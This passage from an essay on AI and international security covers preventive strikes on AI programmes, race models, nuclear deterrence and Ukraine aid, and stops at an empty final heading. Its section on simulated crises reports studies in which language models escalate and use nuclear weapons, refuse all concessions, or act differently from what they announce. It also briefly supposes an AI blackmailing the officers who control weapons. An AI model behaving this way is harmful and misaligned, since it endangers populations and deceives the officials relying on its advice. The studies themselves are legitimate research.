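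The Osirak strike shows how hard it is to judge whether such an attack succeeded. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons, and that its destruction led Saddam Hussein to begin a larger, secret programme. Iraq's defeat in 1991 and the inspections that followed stopped that programme. The 2025 strikes on Iran were not decisive either, since the attackers attacked again within eight months.

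*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, examines when states attacked, or considered attacking, other countries' nuclear programs between 1941 and 2000. States were more likely to do so when they had fought the other country before, when it was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policy interests. China meets all three conditions for the United States, but it also has nuclear weapons, which nearly all the attacked countries lacked.

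### How often power shifts without war

Changes in national strength have sometimes pushed governments toward war. In 1914 Germany's military leaders feared that Russia would be too strong to fight after 1917, when its rearmament programme was due to finish. The German foreign minister later said that the chief of the general staff had urged him that spring to bring about a war soon. Historians still disagree about how much this fear mattered compared with alliances and the crisis in the Balkans.

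Graham Allison, a political scientist at Harvard, listed 16 cases over five centuries in which a rising power challenged a leading one, and 12 of them ended in war. His list is a poor guide to the odds of war, because others would include different rivalries. Neither of his two cases since 1945, the Cold War and the rise of united Germany within Europe, led to war between the rivals.

The United States overtook Britain without a war between them. Britain gave way in a dispute over Venezuela's border in the 1890s and in 1901 accepted American control of a canal through Central America. These concessions fit the slow version of the worked example, in which each bargain differs a little from the last. China's economy has also become much closer in size to America's since 2009 without a war, but both governments had many years to adjust.

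The record therefore gives some support to the idea that speed is dangerous, but it isn't enough to estimate a probability for AI. Historians have no case in which a country went from rough equality to complete military dominance in a year or two. The closest is the American nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949, which ended without an attack. American intelligence analysts had thought the most probable date for a Soviet bomb was 1953, so American leaders could hardly have timed an attack to come just before the 1949 test.

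### Would a state attack an AI programme?

In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Burdette and Demelash (2025) asked whether AGI would create similar pressures. They set aside the technical debate and assumed that rapid progress toward AGI would continue. They then identified the factors that would make leaders more willing to attack and applied them to three scenarios.

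A later version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, finds the danger greatest when leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, that the change will be fast, and that the first country's advantage will last. These beliefs could lead a government to attack even if they were mistaken. Burdette and Demelash still judge the absolute probability of war to be low.

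They also found that a country would be more likely to attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival from getting one. The worked example suggests that this is because the country with the monopoly has a better chance of winning. Suppose it would win a war with probability 0.9 now, but only 0.5 once its rival has AGI too. With a cost of 0.1, fighting is worth 1.7 and peace at most 1.4, so it attacks. For a country that expects to fall behind, the probability of winning might drop by the same amount, from 0.5 to 0.1, but fighting is worth only 0.9 and peace up to 1.0.

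A monopolist would also know that AGI was real, while a country trying to prevent a monopoly would have to act on a forecast. But the United States let its monopoly on nuclear weapons lapse. American leaders had moral objections to starting a war, and in the early years they had too few bombs to be sure of defeating the Soviet Union. A country with AGI might face weaker practical limits, but its leaders could have the same moral objections.

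Some analysts already want governments to plan for preventive strikes. In its August 2026 study of AGI, the think tank CNAS recommended that if China were close to reaching AGI first, Washington should consider striking the data centres involved, possibly before China succeeded. CNAS doesn't set American policy, but Chinese officials can read its advice. Data centres have also become targets in ordinary war, as when Iran bombed Amazon sites in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026.

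#### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) address Americans who want a crash programme to build superintelligence before China does. They assume for the sake of argument what these Americans believe, that superintelligence is near and would give one country military dominance, and ask what else would follow.

Superintelligence would give its first owner decisive military superiority only if it arrived as a sudden leap, because rivals would keep up with gradual progress. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, since a country that could still destroy American cities would not be at America's mercy. But if Chinese leaders expected both a sudden leap and the defeat of deterrence, they would see an American superintelligence project as a threat to their country's survival and have a reason to stop it.

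Katzke and Futerman see only three ways in which the United States could race without a serious risk of war. China might not understand what was at stake, but then it would have no reason to race. The American project might stay secret, though its size makes that unlikely. Or China might think it could win, in which case the race would be close and the United States might lose.

They expect an attacker to look for something short of all-out war, such as cyberattacks, conventional bombing of data centres and chip factories, or even small nuclear weapons. This is the least certain part of the argument, because an attack would have to wipe out the American lead to be worth the risk, and the more it destroyed, the less likely Washington would be to treat it as limited.

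The argument is a strong reply to people who favour racing, because anyone who expects superintelligence to give America complete dominance has to explain why China would wait for that to happen. It is much weaker as a forecast, because governments may not share either belief, and a rival has far less reason to risk nuclear war over a lead that brings wealth without military dominance.

Rendall and his co-authors are more cautious. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over work that looks harmless, but they recall that the United States risked nuclear war over missiles in Cuba in 1962. They think an attack would be most likely if a rival's best AI were visibly improving itself very quickly. They add that China doesn't clearly appear to be racing to superintelligence, at least in public. American talk of a race could push China into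 one.

### What the game models add

RAND researchers have used game theory to work out how a race to AGI could trap both countries. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, model two identical countries that each choose a cautious pace or a faster one with less attention to risk. The first to reach AGI gets A and the second gets B. If either rushes, both pay a cost c for the shared danger, which includes accidents, misuse and war. When only one rushes, the cautious country has a probability x, below one half, of finishing first. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if

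(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by rushing whatever the other does, though both would gain if both held back. Suppose finishing first is worth 10 and finishing second is worth 4. Rushing against a cautious rival raises a country's chance of finishing first from 50 to 70 per cent, which is worth 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. If rushing by either country creates a shared danger that lowers each one's payoff by 1, both rush. If the danger lowers it by 2, mutual caution is stable, because each country prefers to stay cautious as long as the other does. Mutual rushing is also stable, because once one country rushes, the other faces the danger anyway.

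Abraham and colleagues then let the race go on for many rounds. If each country sticks to one pace throughout, caution is stable when

((1 − p) / p) × ((0.5 − x)(A − B) − c) < C − F.

Here p is the chance that AGI does not arrive in a given round. C is what a country gets in that round if both are cautious, and F is what it gets if it alone rushes. With the numbers above and a loss of 1 from the danger, C has to exceed F by only about 0.02 if AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, but by 0.8 if that chance is 80 per cent. Cooperation therefore becomes harder to sustain as AGI gets closer, which is a reason for governments to negotiate early.

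Root (2026) models an attack in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, which Abraham and colleagues do not. He begins with a single choice for the United States and China. Both economies would grow most if the countries cooperated, but he predicts that each would sabotage the other. He then adds "wonder weapons" that AGI might make possible, repeated encounters and the option of striking first, and each addition increases the instability. Conditions for cooperation appear only when he includes dangers that build up for both countries, such as misuse or loss of control.

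In Root's model, repetition increases the pressure to compete, while Abraham and colleagues find that it can support cooperation if each country can punish the other for cheating. Both results are consistent with game theory. If players know which round will be the last, they have no reason to cooperate in it, and therefore none in the round before, and so on back to the first. But the threat of punishment can keep them cooperating if they don't know when the game will end and they care about the future.

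These models can't establish how valuable AGI would be or how much harm the shared danger would do, because the modellers choose those numbers. Sytsma's simulations suggest that a rival expecting AI to improve itself would have a reason to act early, but they also rely on assumed values.

### Is ambiguity or speed the greater danger?

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries know the same things and judge the risks the same way. In practice, governments will disagree about how close AGI is and who is ahead. Two essays in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a RAND volume by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025), draw opposite conclusions about whether a faster race would make this worse.

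Kreps, who had earlier studied attacks on nuclear programmes with Fuhrmann, argues that the most dangerous time is the uncertain period before AGI arrives. Governments can't see what their rivals have or intend, so they assume the worst. She compares this period to 1945 to 1962, when the superpowers knew little about each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A faster race that everyone could follow would shorten the dangerous period. She also thinks AGI itself could make crises safer. Governments could use it to simulate how a rival would respond to sanctions or a blockade, and even partial agreement on the likely results would give diplomats a basis for negotiation.

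Her argument depends on moderate openness, such as published test results and visible signs of how much computing each country uses. She admits that a country that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides its own.

Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher who used to work at OpenAI, thinks speed itself is the problem. Companies that race have less time to test their systems. He observes that outside testing of new models now lasts days or weeks, whereas two years earlier companies sometimes held models back for many months. Governments under pressure would make similar compromises with military AI. One result could be a "flash war", in which automated systems on two sides react to each other faster than people can step in.

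Brundage also expects fast progress to tempt governments to attack first. He calls this preemptive war, although "preventive" is the more usual word when no enemy attack is imminent. The Cold War superpowers had years to develop ideas such as mutual deterrence and set up ways to communicate. AI could change the balance of power within weeks or months, and a government that thought it was about to lose its nuclear deterrent might strike on incomplete information.

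The bargaining model helps clarify their disagreement, since Kreps is mostly concerned with private information and Brundage with rapid shifts in power. In the two-period example, both states know everything about each other and still fight, so openness alone would not stop a preventive war. It might even show a declining state exactly when to start one. In 1961, for example, American officials announced that the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons, and some historians think this helped persuade Nikita Khrushchev to put missiles in Cuba.

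A shift could still be fast enough to prevent an attack, if it were over before a rival could prepare one. But nobody could rely on this in advance, and a government that feared being too late might attack sooner.

Brundage has the better argument on speed, and recent progress is closer to his timetable than to Kreps's. He predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people, while Kreps thought full AGI was 15 to 30 years away. But his evidence of hurried testing supports his claim about accidents more than his claim about war. Kreps is right that secrecy makes every other danger worse, because even in a slow race, two sides that didn't know what the other was doing would have years in which to make mistakes.

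### Why an attack may never come

Leaders may not believe that AGI would transform the balance of power. Superintelligence has never existed, and Rendall and his co-authors expect many policymakers to dismiss it as science fiction. This disbelief makes preventive war less likely, but it also makes governments less careful about losing control of their own systems.

An attack may also fail. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that a country could credibly threaten to destroy hundreds of AI sites without using nuclear weapons. He also thinks that intelligence about a rival's progress would be too unreliable and that leaders would have no clear threshold for acting. China has few of the largest known AI data centres, but it could use hidden ones, and its engineers could keep copies of a trained model in many places. An attacker would also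 have to destroy the chips that run the model.

A strike is less attractive when it is unlikely to work. In the two-period example, a strike that stopped the rival's rise would raise the declining state's later bargaining position from 0.1 to 0.6. If the strike had only a one in five chance of working, the expected gain would be 0.1, and the strike would be a mistake if retaliation did more harm than that. A government could also use cyberattacks, which cost less and are easier to deny. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines the claim that states will use both cyberattacks and bombing to stop a rival's superintelligence project. A hidden cyberattack is less likely than bombing to start a war, but the damage may also be easier to repair.

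These obstacles would probably deter most governments most of the time, so Burdette and Demelash's low estimate is reasonable. But the obstacles offer less protection if leaders change their minds quickly. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports a series of exercises on how Washington should respond to AGI. Participants who expected a first-mover advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. They did not have to live with the consequences, but the result suggests that a change in what officials believe could quickly change what they are willing to do.

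In *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark (2025) drew on Burdette and Demelash's work to describe a dilemma for people who advise governments. They can explain how powerful AI may become, which could make an attack more likely, or say little and hope that things turn out well. Saying little is the riskier choice, because leaders will hear anyway if AI does begin to improve itself rapidly. Those who had never considered the possibility would then have only weeks to decide whether a rival's progress was real and whether a strike could stop it.

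## Whether AI could undo nuclear deterrence

A government thinking of attacking a rival's AI programme has to consider whether the rival could retaliate with nuclear weapons. China, Russia and the United States could all do so today, even after suffering a nuclear attack, an ability strategists call a secure second strike. People who predict that superintelligence would let one country dominate all the others usually assume that AI would take this ability away from the others.

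### Why a weak country can deter a strong one

For most of history, an army had to defeat the defending army before it could destroy the cities behind it. The economist Thomas Schelling pointed out that nuclear weapons remove that step. A country losing on every battlefield can still destroy its enemy's capital if some of its nuclear weapons survive, receive an order to fire and get past the enemy's defences.

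Nuclear powers try to deploy their weapons so that no enemy could destroy them all at once. Missile submarines hide in the ocean, trucks carry missiles along roads and into tunnels, and bombers can take off on warning of an attack. An American missile submarine can carry about 90 warheads, so even one that survived an attack could destroy most of a country's large cities.

James Fearon's *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, a September 2025 chapter in the RAND volume by Kreps and colleagues, uses North Korea as an example of how nuclear weapons can protect a weak state from a much stronger one. North Korea has a tiny economy, fewer than half as many people as South Korea, and 7 per cent as many as the United States. It would need a powerful ally to deter an invasion if it had no nuclear weapons, but having them makes it fairly safe from one, even though the United States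 has thousands more warheads. The example isn't perfect, because North Korea also has a treaty with China and enough conventional artillery to devastate Seoul.

A secure second strike doesn't protect everything a country wants. Fearon compares conventional war to a wrestling match, which the stronger side can win even if it cares less about the outcome. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A government will accept a very high risk for its own survival but a much lower one for a strip of borderland, so nuclear powers can still fight over smaller stakes.

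### The arithmetic of a disarming strike

Suppose a country has 100 launchers, and an attacker has a 99 per cent chance of destroying each one, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all 100 is

0.99^100 ≈ 0.37,

so at least one survives with probability 63 per cent. To have a 95 per cent chance of destroying them all, the attacker would need a 99.95 per cent chance against each.

In practice, the chances of destroying each launcher aren't independent. Launchers share designs, hiding places and crew habits, so one discovery could expose many of them. Suppose the average chance of destroying a launcher is still 99 per cent, but there is a 95 per cent chance that the attacker's method works, destroying each launcher with probability 99.99 per cent. In the other 5 per cent of cases, something the attacker overlooked cuts that probability to about 80 per cent. The chance of destroying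 every launcher rises from 37 to 94 per cent, but when the method fails, about 20 launchers survive, compared with the one or two that would typically survive a failed attack if the chances were independent.

Correlation therefore makes a perfect strike more likely and a failed one much worse. It is also why countries pay for several kinds of nuclear force, since a method that exposes every submarine doesn't help find truck-mounted missiles inside a mountain.

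### Finding submarines and mobile launchers

Seawater absorbs light and most radio waves, so navies search for submarines mainly by sound. The ocean is noisy and modern submarines are very quiet. AI could find faint patterns in recordings from many microphones, or slight disturbances of the surface in satellite images. But it can't recover a signal that no sensor detected. An attacker would have to fill huge areas of ocean with sensors and keep them working, while the other side cut the sensors' cables or fed them false sounds.

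The danger is greater for some countries than for others. China has only six missile submarines, which are noisier than American ones, and any boat in port is an easy target. If the oceans did become transparent, countries could move their submarines. Fearon passes on a suggestion that the United States, Russia and China could keep missile submarines in Lake Superior, Lake Baikal and Lake Qinghai, where enemy submarine hunters couldn't follow.

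Truck-mounted missile launchers are easier to see but harder to hit. A missile fired from another continent takes about 30 minutes to arrive. In that time a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where it started, an area of about 1,250 square kilometres. Roads narrow the search, but the attacker would still have to watch the truck throughout the missile's flight and keep correcting the missile's aim. AI makes it much faster to search satellite images for trucks. The defender can respond with tunnels, jamming and cheap decoys, and can use AI to plan the deception.

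### Missile defence

In space, a light balloon follows the same path as a heavy warhead because there is no air to slow it down. An interceptor has to tell them apart while everything is moving at several kilometres a second. Better software would help, but the attacker can add more balloons. It can also use hypersonic missiles that change course unpredictably, or send warheads partway around the Earth to arrive from an unexpected direction. If a country fired 600 warheads and the defence stopped 99 per cent of them, six would still get through.

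Fearon considers a disarming strike and a perfect defence separately, and finds both very unlikely. Combining a strike with a defence would be more dangerous, because the defence would only have to stop the few missiles that survived the strike. The table assumes 100 launchers with one warhead each, and a defence that has a 90 per cent chance of stopping each warhead, independently of the others.

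| Chance of destroying each launcher | Chance that at least one survives | Chance that at least one warhead gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 99.4% | 39% |
| 99% | 63% | 10% |
| 99.9% | 10% | 1% |

Even a 10 per cent chance of losing a city would deter most leaders from attacking. But these figures explain why a rival worries about defences that could never stop a full attack.

The rival can also deliver nuclear weapons without missiles. Russia has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo with a very long range, apparently in part because of American missile defences. Fearon adds that a country could smuggle small nuclear bombs into its enemy's cities in advance, as traffickers smuggle drugs. Hidden bombs would restore deterrence, but the government that hid them would find them hard to control, and if the other side discovered one, that alone could start a war.

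### Interference with command systems

An attacker could try to block the order to fire instead of destroying the weapons. This needs less new hardware than searching the oceans, and AI is already good at finding flaws in software. The main obstacle is the air gap, which means keeping critical computers off outside networks. Weisiger (2025), in *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, argues that even AGI would have no reliable way to cross one. Still, an air gap makes an attack slow and uncertain, not impossible. The Stuxnet program, which damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, reached computers that had no internet connection, probably on a USB drive.

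Fearon recommends stricter air gaps, strong encryption and printed tables of random codes. He notes that disabling communications would only gain time for the attacker, who would then have to bomb the weapons or overthrow the government. Some countries have prepared for the loss of their leaders altogether. Each British missile submarine carries a handwritten letter from the prime minister with instructions for that case. Such instructions make an attack on the command system less useful, but they leave a few officers to decide whether the government is gone.

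People are the weakest part of any command system. Fearon admits he has no answer to an AI that could brainwash or blackmail the officers who control the weapons, though he thinks nuclear war would then be only one of many problems. A forged order in a general's voice is a more realistic danger, but codes that two officers must check separately are a good defence against it.

### Faster decisions under pressure

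A missile fired between Russia and the United States takes about half an hour to arrive, and one fired from a submarine near the coast takes less. AI can't lengthen that time, but it could help leaders use it well by comparing data from many sensors. It could also waste that time by overwhelming leaders with reports they can't check. Rendall and colleagues also warn that an enemy could manipulate the AI, and that leaders might rely on it too much.

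The best remedy is a force so secure that leaders can wait for explosions on the ground to confirm an attack before they respond. A president who doubts that the submarines will survive has a reason to fire on warning, or to let a machine do so. The Soviet Union built a partly automatic system, known as Dead Hand, to launch its missiles if an attack killed its leaders. Rendall and colleagues think automation could appeal to weaker states that are falling further behind.

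*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) reports that all the nuclear-armed states except Israel and North Korea, seven of the nine, have said in some form that humans will keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. These pledges still allow AI to write the warnings and options that a leader sees. They are also hard to check. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nobody has a method for verifying that an advanced model won't make catastrophic military decisions.

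### Fearon's case that deterrence will survive

Fearon argues that all these routes face limits that greater intelligence would not remove. The most important is that nobody can rehearse the destruction of another country's entire nuclear force, whereas engineers can improve an air traffic system through years of daily use. To be 95 per cent confident of a 99.95 per cent success rate against each launcher, an attacker would need about 5,800 trials in a row without a failure. AI could simulate millions of attacks instead, but every simulation would rest on guesses about where the weapons were and how their crews would behave.

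Thousands of sensors, missiles and people would also have to work as planned, and small facts that the attacker didn't know could decide the result. Fearon draws on *Deterrence Under Uncertainty* (2023), in which the RAND researcher Edward Geist makes a more technical version of this argument. Geist argues that combining data from many sensors into one reliable picture of a hidden force may require more computation than any machine could perform, even a quantum computer. The defender can make the task harder by adding decoys. An attacker might get by with approximate answers, but a strike that must destroy nearly the whole force leaves little room for error.

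Fearon's other limit is randomness. If a submarine commander chooses a patrol route by tossing a coin in private, no AI can work out the route beforehand. But a good enough sensor could still find the submarine once it sailed, so randomness protects weapons only as long as they are also hard to detect.

Several writers on superintelligence expect it to undo nuclear deterrence. Leopold Aschenbrenner thinks it could find submarines and mobile launchers and build defences that stop every missile, and Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have raised similar possibilities. Their best argument is that the robot factories Aschenbrenner imagines might produce sensors and interceptors faster than a rival could respond. Fearon relies heavily on countermeasures, and some of them, such as new submarines, take many years to build, though decoys and better codes take much less time.

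Fearon also complains that we can't discuss policy if we assume AGI can do anything the laws of physics allow. He doubts that anyone can usefully define superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues reply that a threat can be hard to conceive of without being improbable. They observe that viruses were once hard to imagine, yet biological warfare became a real danger. Their reply concerns superintelligence escaping human control, but it applies to nuclear forces too, and it is a good reason not to treat Fearon's list of limits as complete. However, planners also need some estimate of how likely a breakthrough is, and the reply gives no reason to think one is likely.

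Fearon is more convincing about the AI of the next few years than about a world in which one country has both superintelligence and a far larger industrial base. In the next few years, a disarming strike would need a vast amount of equipment that rivals could see and prepare for. Weisiger points out that even if a country had both advantages, one retaliatory weapon reaching its target could do intolerable harm, so a rational leader would almost never attempt such a strike.

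### Why a false belief could be enough

If Chinese leaders wrongly concluded that American AI could track all their mobile missiles, then in a crisis they might send the missiles out of their shelters, give local commanders authority to fire them, or plan to launch as soon as they received warning of an attack. American satellites would detect the movement, and American leaders might think an attack was coming. A false alarm like the Soviet one of 1983 would be far more dangerous in those conditions.

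Fearon thinks this kind of mutual fear is more likely to cause a nuclear war than a planned surprise attack. Rendall and colleagues agree that fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire even if the fear were unjustified.

Weisiger expects military AI to be destabilizing only if leaders accept exaggerated claims about it. This isn't very reassuring, because AI companies and defence ministries have reasons to exaggerate, and no government can prove that it lacks a secret way of finding submarines. China would have to judge American abilities from budgets, public claims and whatever its spies could steal.

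### Language models in simulated crises

AI may soon help write the advice that leaders read in a crisis, so researchers have tested how language models behave in simulated crises. The best-known early experiment is *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. In each game, one model controlled eight fictional countries for 14 simulated days, and each country could choose among 27 actions, from trade talks to a nuclear strike. All five models escalated, often suddenly, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons.

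*Human vs. Machine* (2024) compared models with 107 national security experts in a fictional U.S.-China crisis with no nuclear options. The models and the experts agreed on about half of the 21 possible actions. How aggressive the models were depended partly on whether the researchers had them act out a discussion among the players or just asked for a decision.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models for much longer. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, both players announced an intention and secretly chose an action, which did not have to match the stated intention. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, meant for the battlefield, in 95 per cent of the games. In 76 per cent, a player threatened a strategic nuclear attack on the other's homeland. The one game without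 nuclear use was between two copies of GPT-5.2.

The models chose all-out nuclear war far less often. It occurred three times, and only one of those was a deliberate choice, by Gemini. In the other two, a rule that simulated accidents replaced GPT-5.2's choice with a more extreme one. In about 650 choices, no model made any of the eight concessions on offer. Opponents backed down after only a quarter of nuclear threats and strikes.

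Deadlines seemed to matter a great deal. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 per cent of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one. Payne acknowledges that the two sets of games also used different scenarios, so time pressure may not explain the whole difference.

Jensen and colleagues ran a broader, simpler study. They asked eight models to choose among fixed options in 151 scenarios, varied the country and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of answers, depending on the model. They recommended actual use in less than 2 per cent. On average, they recommended either a threat or use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and 10 per cent when advising the United States.

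The answers were also inconsistent. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same question about escalation five times, it gave the same answer every time in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. An official who asked only once would not see this variation.

Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that the language a model reasons in can affect whether it launches a nuclear strike. He tested nine models, with 30 runs for each condition. In one scenario, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 was already winning, it launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and in 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese, from the same English prompt. But the opponent had no nuclear weapons and couldn't retaliate, so the game tests a model's restraint but not whether fear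 of retaliation would deter it.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of the 2026 experiments, with very different results.

| Experiment | What GPT-5.2 had to do | How often it chose nuclear use |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a nuclear power through a long crisis | Tactical use in 64% of its games |
| Touchent | Make one final move against a defenceless opponent | 93–100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options | Under 2% of answers |

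These rates don't measure the same thing, since a long game offers many chances to use a weapon. Even so, no single number can describe how likely the model is to start a nuclear war.

The rules of the game may explain much of the variation. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) set up a border crisis between two nuclear powers and let the AI players choose their own goals and moves. The players avoided war, even after one side received extra nuclear weapons. When the researchers told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the crisis ended in nuclear war. They ran each version only a few times, so this explanation is still a hypothesis, though a promising one.

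Users can also make models more cautious. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) repeated part of the Rivera experiment with one small model. Asking it to think about de-escalation before acting cut its average escalation score by 57 per cent. Nuclear actions fell from about six in ten games to none. They conclude that calls to restrict such models in national security are premature. But a general who wanted bolder options could presumably instruct a model to be more aggressive just as easily.

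### What the games can tell us about governments

In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that games between models are evidence about models, not about human leaders. A model has no family in the target city and no memory of Hiroshima. Its training data includes far more writing by strategists about threats than about how to accept defeat. Governments also publicly exaggerate their readiness to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on it, and their private doubts rarely reach the training data.

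Payne's 95 per cent does not forecast what presidents would do, because human leaders have gone through several nuclear crises since 1945 without using nuclear weapons. The games are more useful as tests of a possible AI adviser. They show that its recommendation can depend on a deadline, a stated goal or the language it reasons in, and an official in a hurry might not think to check any of these. None of the studies measured whether such advice changes what a human leader decides. That question matters most for governments that have promised to keep people in control.

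### American promises and China's build-up

AI could also change how much allies trust the American promise to defend them. If Americans expected to destroy most of an enemy's missiles and intercept the rest, keeping the promise would be less dangerous for them, and allies might trust it more. Allies would trust it less if they thought that American submarines had become easy to find.

An ally might then want its own bomb. Most South Koreans already favour one in opinion polls. But a new nuclear state would start with a small force, which is the kind most exposed to better detection. If an attacker had a 99 per cent chance of destroying each of ten launchers, it would destroy all ten about nine times out of ten. The ally would be least secure in its first years as a nuclear power, when its rivals would have the strongest reason to attack.

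An American advantage that reassured Japan would also alarm China, which is already expanding its nuclear arsenal. The Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 in mid-2024, and expected more than 1,000 by 2030. China has also built more than 300 missile silos. In the earlier example, going from 100 launchers to 300 raises the chance that at least one survives from 63 to 95 per cent. An attacker can locate silos, but has to use at least one accurate warhead on each.

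Researchers found China's new silo fields in satellite images in 2021, before the current AI boom, so AI can't be the main cause of the buildup. China may fear an American first strike backed by missile defences, or it may want to keep the United States out of a war over Taiwan. If China is mainly afraid of a first strike, advances in American AI would encourage it to build more, and Washington could easily mistake the expansion for preparation to attack Taiwan.

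China's larger nuclear force may change American promises to defend allies less than one would expect from the number of warheads. A president who wouldn't risk Los Angeles to save Seoul when China had 200 warheads wouldn't do it when China had 1,000. But the extra warheads reduce the hope that an American first strike and missile defences could limit American losses to a few cities. Allies who relied on that hope would have to decide whether they still trusted the promises.

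## What the war in Ukraine shows about guarantees and cheap weapons

Allies who wonder whether to trust American promises often look at Ukraine, which gave up the nuclear weapons on its soil in return for written assurances. Russia has since seized about a fifth of Ukraine's territory. The war tests the beliefs that nobody changes borders in Europe by force, that American promises hold, and that expensive forces beat cheap ones, since drones costing a few hundred dollars now do much of the killing.

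### What the Budapest Memorandum promised

When the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, about 1,900 strategic nuclear warheads remained in Ukraine, more than Britain, France and China had combined. Moscow, however, kept the codes for firing them. In December 1994 Ukraine joined the treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and Russia, the United States and Britain signed a short memorandum with it in Budapest. The last warheads left for Russia in 1996.

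The three governments promised to respect Ukraine's borders and not to use force or economic pressure against it. They also promised to seek help for Ukraine from the United Nations Security Council, where Russia has a veto, if anyone attacked or threatened it with nuclear weapons. They would consult if questions arose about these commitments.

The Budapest Memorandum does not oblige anyone to fight for Ukraine. American negotiators insisted on the English word "assurances" because the United States reserved "guarantees" for allies it had promised to defend. The Ukrainian text uses a word that means guarantees, which helps explain why many Ukrainians feel betrayed. Russia broke the memorandum when it seized Crimea in 2014, and again in 2022, while the United States and Britain complied with its literal terms.

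Washington had never offered Ukraine extended deterrence, so the invasion is poor evidence about how well extended deterrence works. In December 2021, while Russian forces were gathering on the border, Joe Biden ruled out sending American troops. He threatened instead to impose sanctions on Russia and send Ukraine more weapons, but this failed to deter the invasion.

The political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that Ukraine should keep a nuclear force because Russia would one day try to retake the country. His forecast about Russia now looks right. But Ukraine would have needed years and a lot of money to gain real control of the weapons, and Russia would have had a strong reason to attack before Ukraine succeeded. Governments thinking of giving up a nuclear programme will probably still remember that Ukraine disarmed and Russia then invaded it.

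### Aid from America and Europe

American weapons did much to keep Ukraine in the war, but the supply has been unreliable. Republicans in Congress held up a $61 billion package for about six months, until April 2024. Ukrainian gunners rationed shells that winter, and Russia took the town of Avdiivka. In March 2025, after a quarrel with Volodymyr Zelensky in the Oval Office, Donald Trump stopped weapons deliveries and intelligence sharing for about a week. The Pentagon briefly held back air-defence missiles that July.

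New American donations then largely ended. The Kiel Institute's *Ukraine Support Tracker*, which counts what each government allocates, reported during 2025 that Europe had added only about €4.2 billion in new military aid, far too little to fill the gap. In May and June 2026, however, European institutions allocated nearly €11 billion through a new loan scheme, according to the Kiel Institute. 15min's *Birželį smarkiai išaugo karinė pagalba Ukrainai, nepaisant ilgalaikio trūkumo* reported that military aid in June was the highest since American funding stopped. Financial and humanitarian aid was still well below the previous year's level. Berry's *Europe Struggles to Sustain Support for Ukraine* (Carnegie Endowment, 2026) argues that European leaders have yet to find the compromises that would make the support last.

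Europe now pays for most of the aid, but it still buys many of the weapons from American factories. An American president could no longer put pressure on Ukraine by cutting donations, but could still hurt it badly by refusing to sell interceptors for Patriot, the American system that Ukraine relies on to shoot down ballistic missiles.

### How far nuclear threats worked

Vladimir Putin put his nuclear forces on alert three days after the invasion began, and in September 2022 he said he was not bluffing. NATO refused to send troops or shoot down Russian aircraft over Ukraine. Its members sent tanks, long-range missiles and F-16 fighters only after months of argument, partly because they feared escalation.

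Russia did not use a nuclear weapon after any of these deliveries, or when Ukrainian troops occupied part of its Kursk region in August 2024. The caution may still have been justified. The danger was probably greatest in the autumn of 2022, when the Russian army was retreating, and American officials took it very seriously. Deterrence also restrained Russia, which did not attack the depots in Poland through which most of the weapons passed.

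The result fits Robert Powell's model of a nuclear crisis as an auction of risk. Western governments would risk a good deal of Russian anger to arm Ukraine, but not a direct war with Russia. The limits have moved, and by December 2026 the British defence secretary reportedly favoured having NATO intercept Russian missiles over Ukraine.

### The front and the talks in December 2026

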